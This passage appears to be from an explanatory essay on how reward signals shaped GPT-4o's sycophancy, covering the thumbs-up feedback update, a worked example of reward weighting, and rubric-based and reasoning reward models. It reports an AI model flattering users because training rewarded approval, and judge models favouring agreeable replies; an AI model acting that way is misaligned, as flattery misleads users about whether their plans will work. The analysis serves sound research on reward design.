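OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals for such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

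A small change in how the scores are weighted can reverse what training rewards. Suppose flattery lowers the main score by 1 point and raises the user-feedback score by 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.2 (−0.8 + 0.6), but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it raises the total by 0.2 (−0.7 + 0.9). These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it was likely to repeat any error in the training signal. The gold scorer in overoptimization experiments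 has the same weakness when it has the same error as the proxy.

The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can favour a model its developer considers worse, but much weaker evidence about why. The chatbot's praise may have led users to expect bad plans to work, which would be a mistaken forecast. Users may also have simply enjoyed the praise, or the reward model may have exaggerated a mild preference in the feedback. OpenAI described its analysis as an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial alone. It gave no results for a model trained with only the thumbs signal added, and no ratings from users who had learned how the advice turned out.

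A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can rate an actual outcome rather than an expected one, as when someone runs a piece of code before rating it. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Raters' expectations matter more for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said people had begun to seek from ChatGPT, because the results of that advice take longer to appear.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings collected later should catch mistakes that users discover, as hindsight ratings did in the RLHS study, but a user can stay satisfied with a flattering assistant for a long time.

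### How developers now build rewards

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes the main types of reward model for preferences. Models that output a single number still lead the standard benchmarks, but their scores are opaque and respond to surface features. Others write out their reasoning before scoring a reply, and a third type combines judgments on separate written criteria. Developers can also use checkable answers and, as OpenAI did, user feedback.

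Checkable answers reduce the problem most. If a program compares an answer with the known solution, or runs the code, nobody has to guess whether it worked. Raters and reward models still have to predict anything the check leaves out. Code that passes every test today may still be hard to maintain next year, and a rater or reward model that scores its readability is predicting that difficulty.

When a reward model reasons before scoring, some of its forecasts become visible. It might write that the traveller will arrive at 9:40, and a developer can compare that claim with the timetable. This helps most if the model can look up facts that raters would miss. But the written reasoning may leave out what affected the score, and *Support Vector Rubrics* notes that scores from models that reason first vary more from run to run. The chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges strongly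 preferred agreeable replies, which suggests that general ability doesn't solve the problem by itself.

Written criteria move the forecast from the rater to whoever writes them. A criterion such as "the recommended train runs on Mondays" replaces a guess with a fact. A criterion such as "the reply gives a clear plan" relies on the writer's belief that clear plans turn out well. If the only criterion is that the reply is "helpful", the judge has to make the whole forecast.

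The weights on the criteria can again hide the raters' forecast. *Support Vector Rubrics* learns these weights from preferences, along with a bank of criteria from which it selects a few for each prompt. If raters often overlook the footnote about Mondays, they will favour replies that give a definite departure time over replies that name a train that runs that day. A method that fits those choices may then give "states a definite time" a large weight and "the train runs that day" a small one. Each criterion would look sensible on its own, but the weights would still reflect the raters' mistake. A developer could look for this by fitting the weights once to foresight ratings and once to hindsight ratings of the same replies, then checking which criteria have less weight in the hindsight fit.
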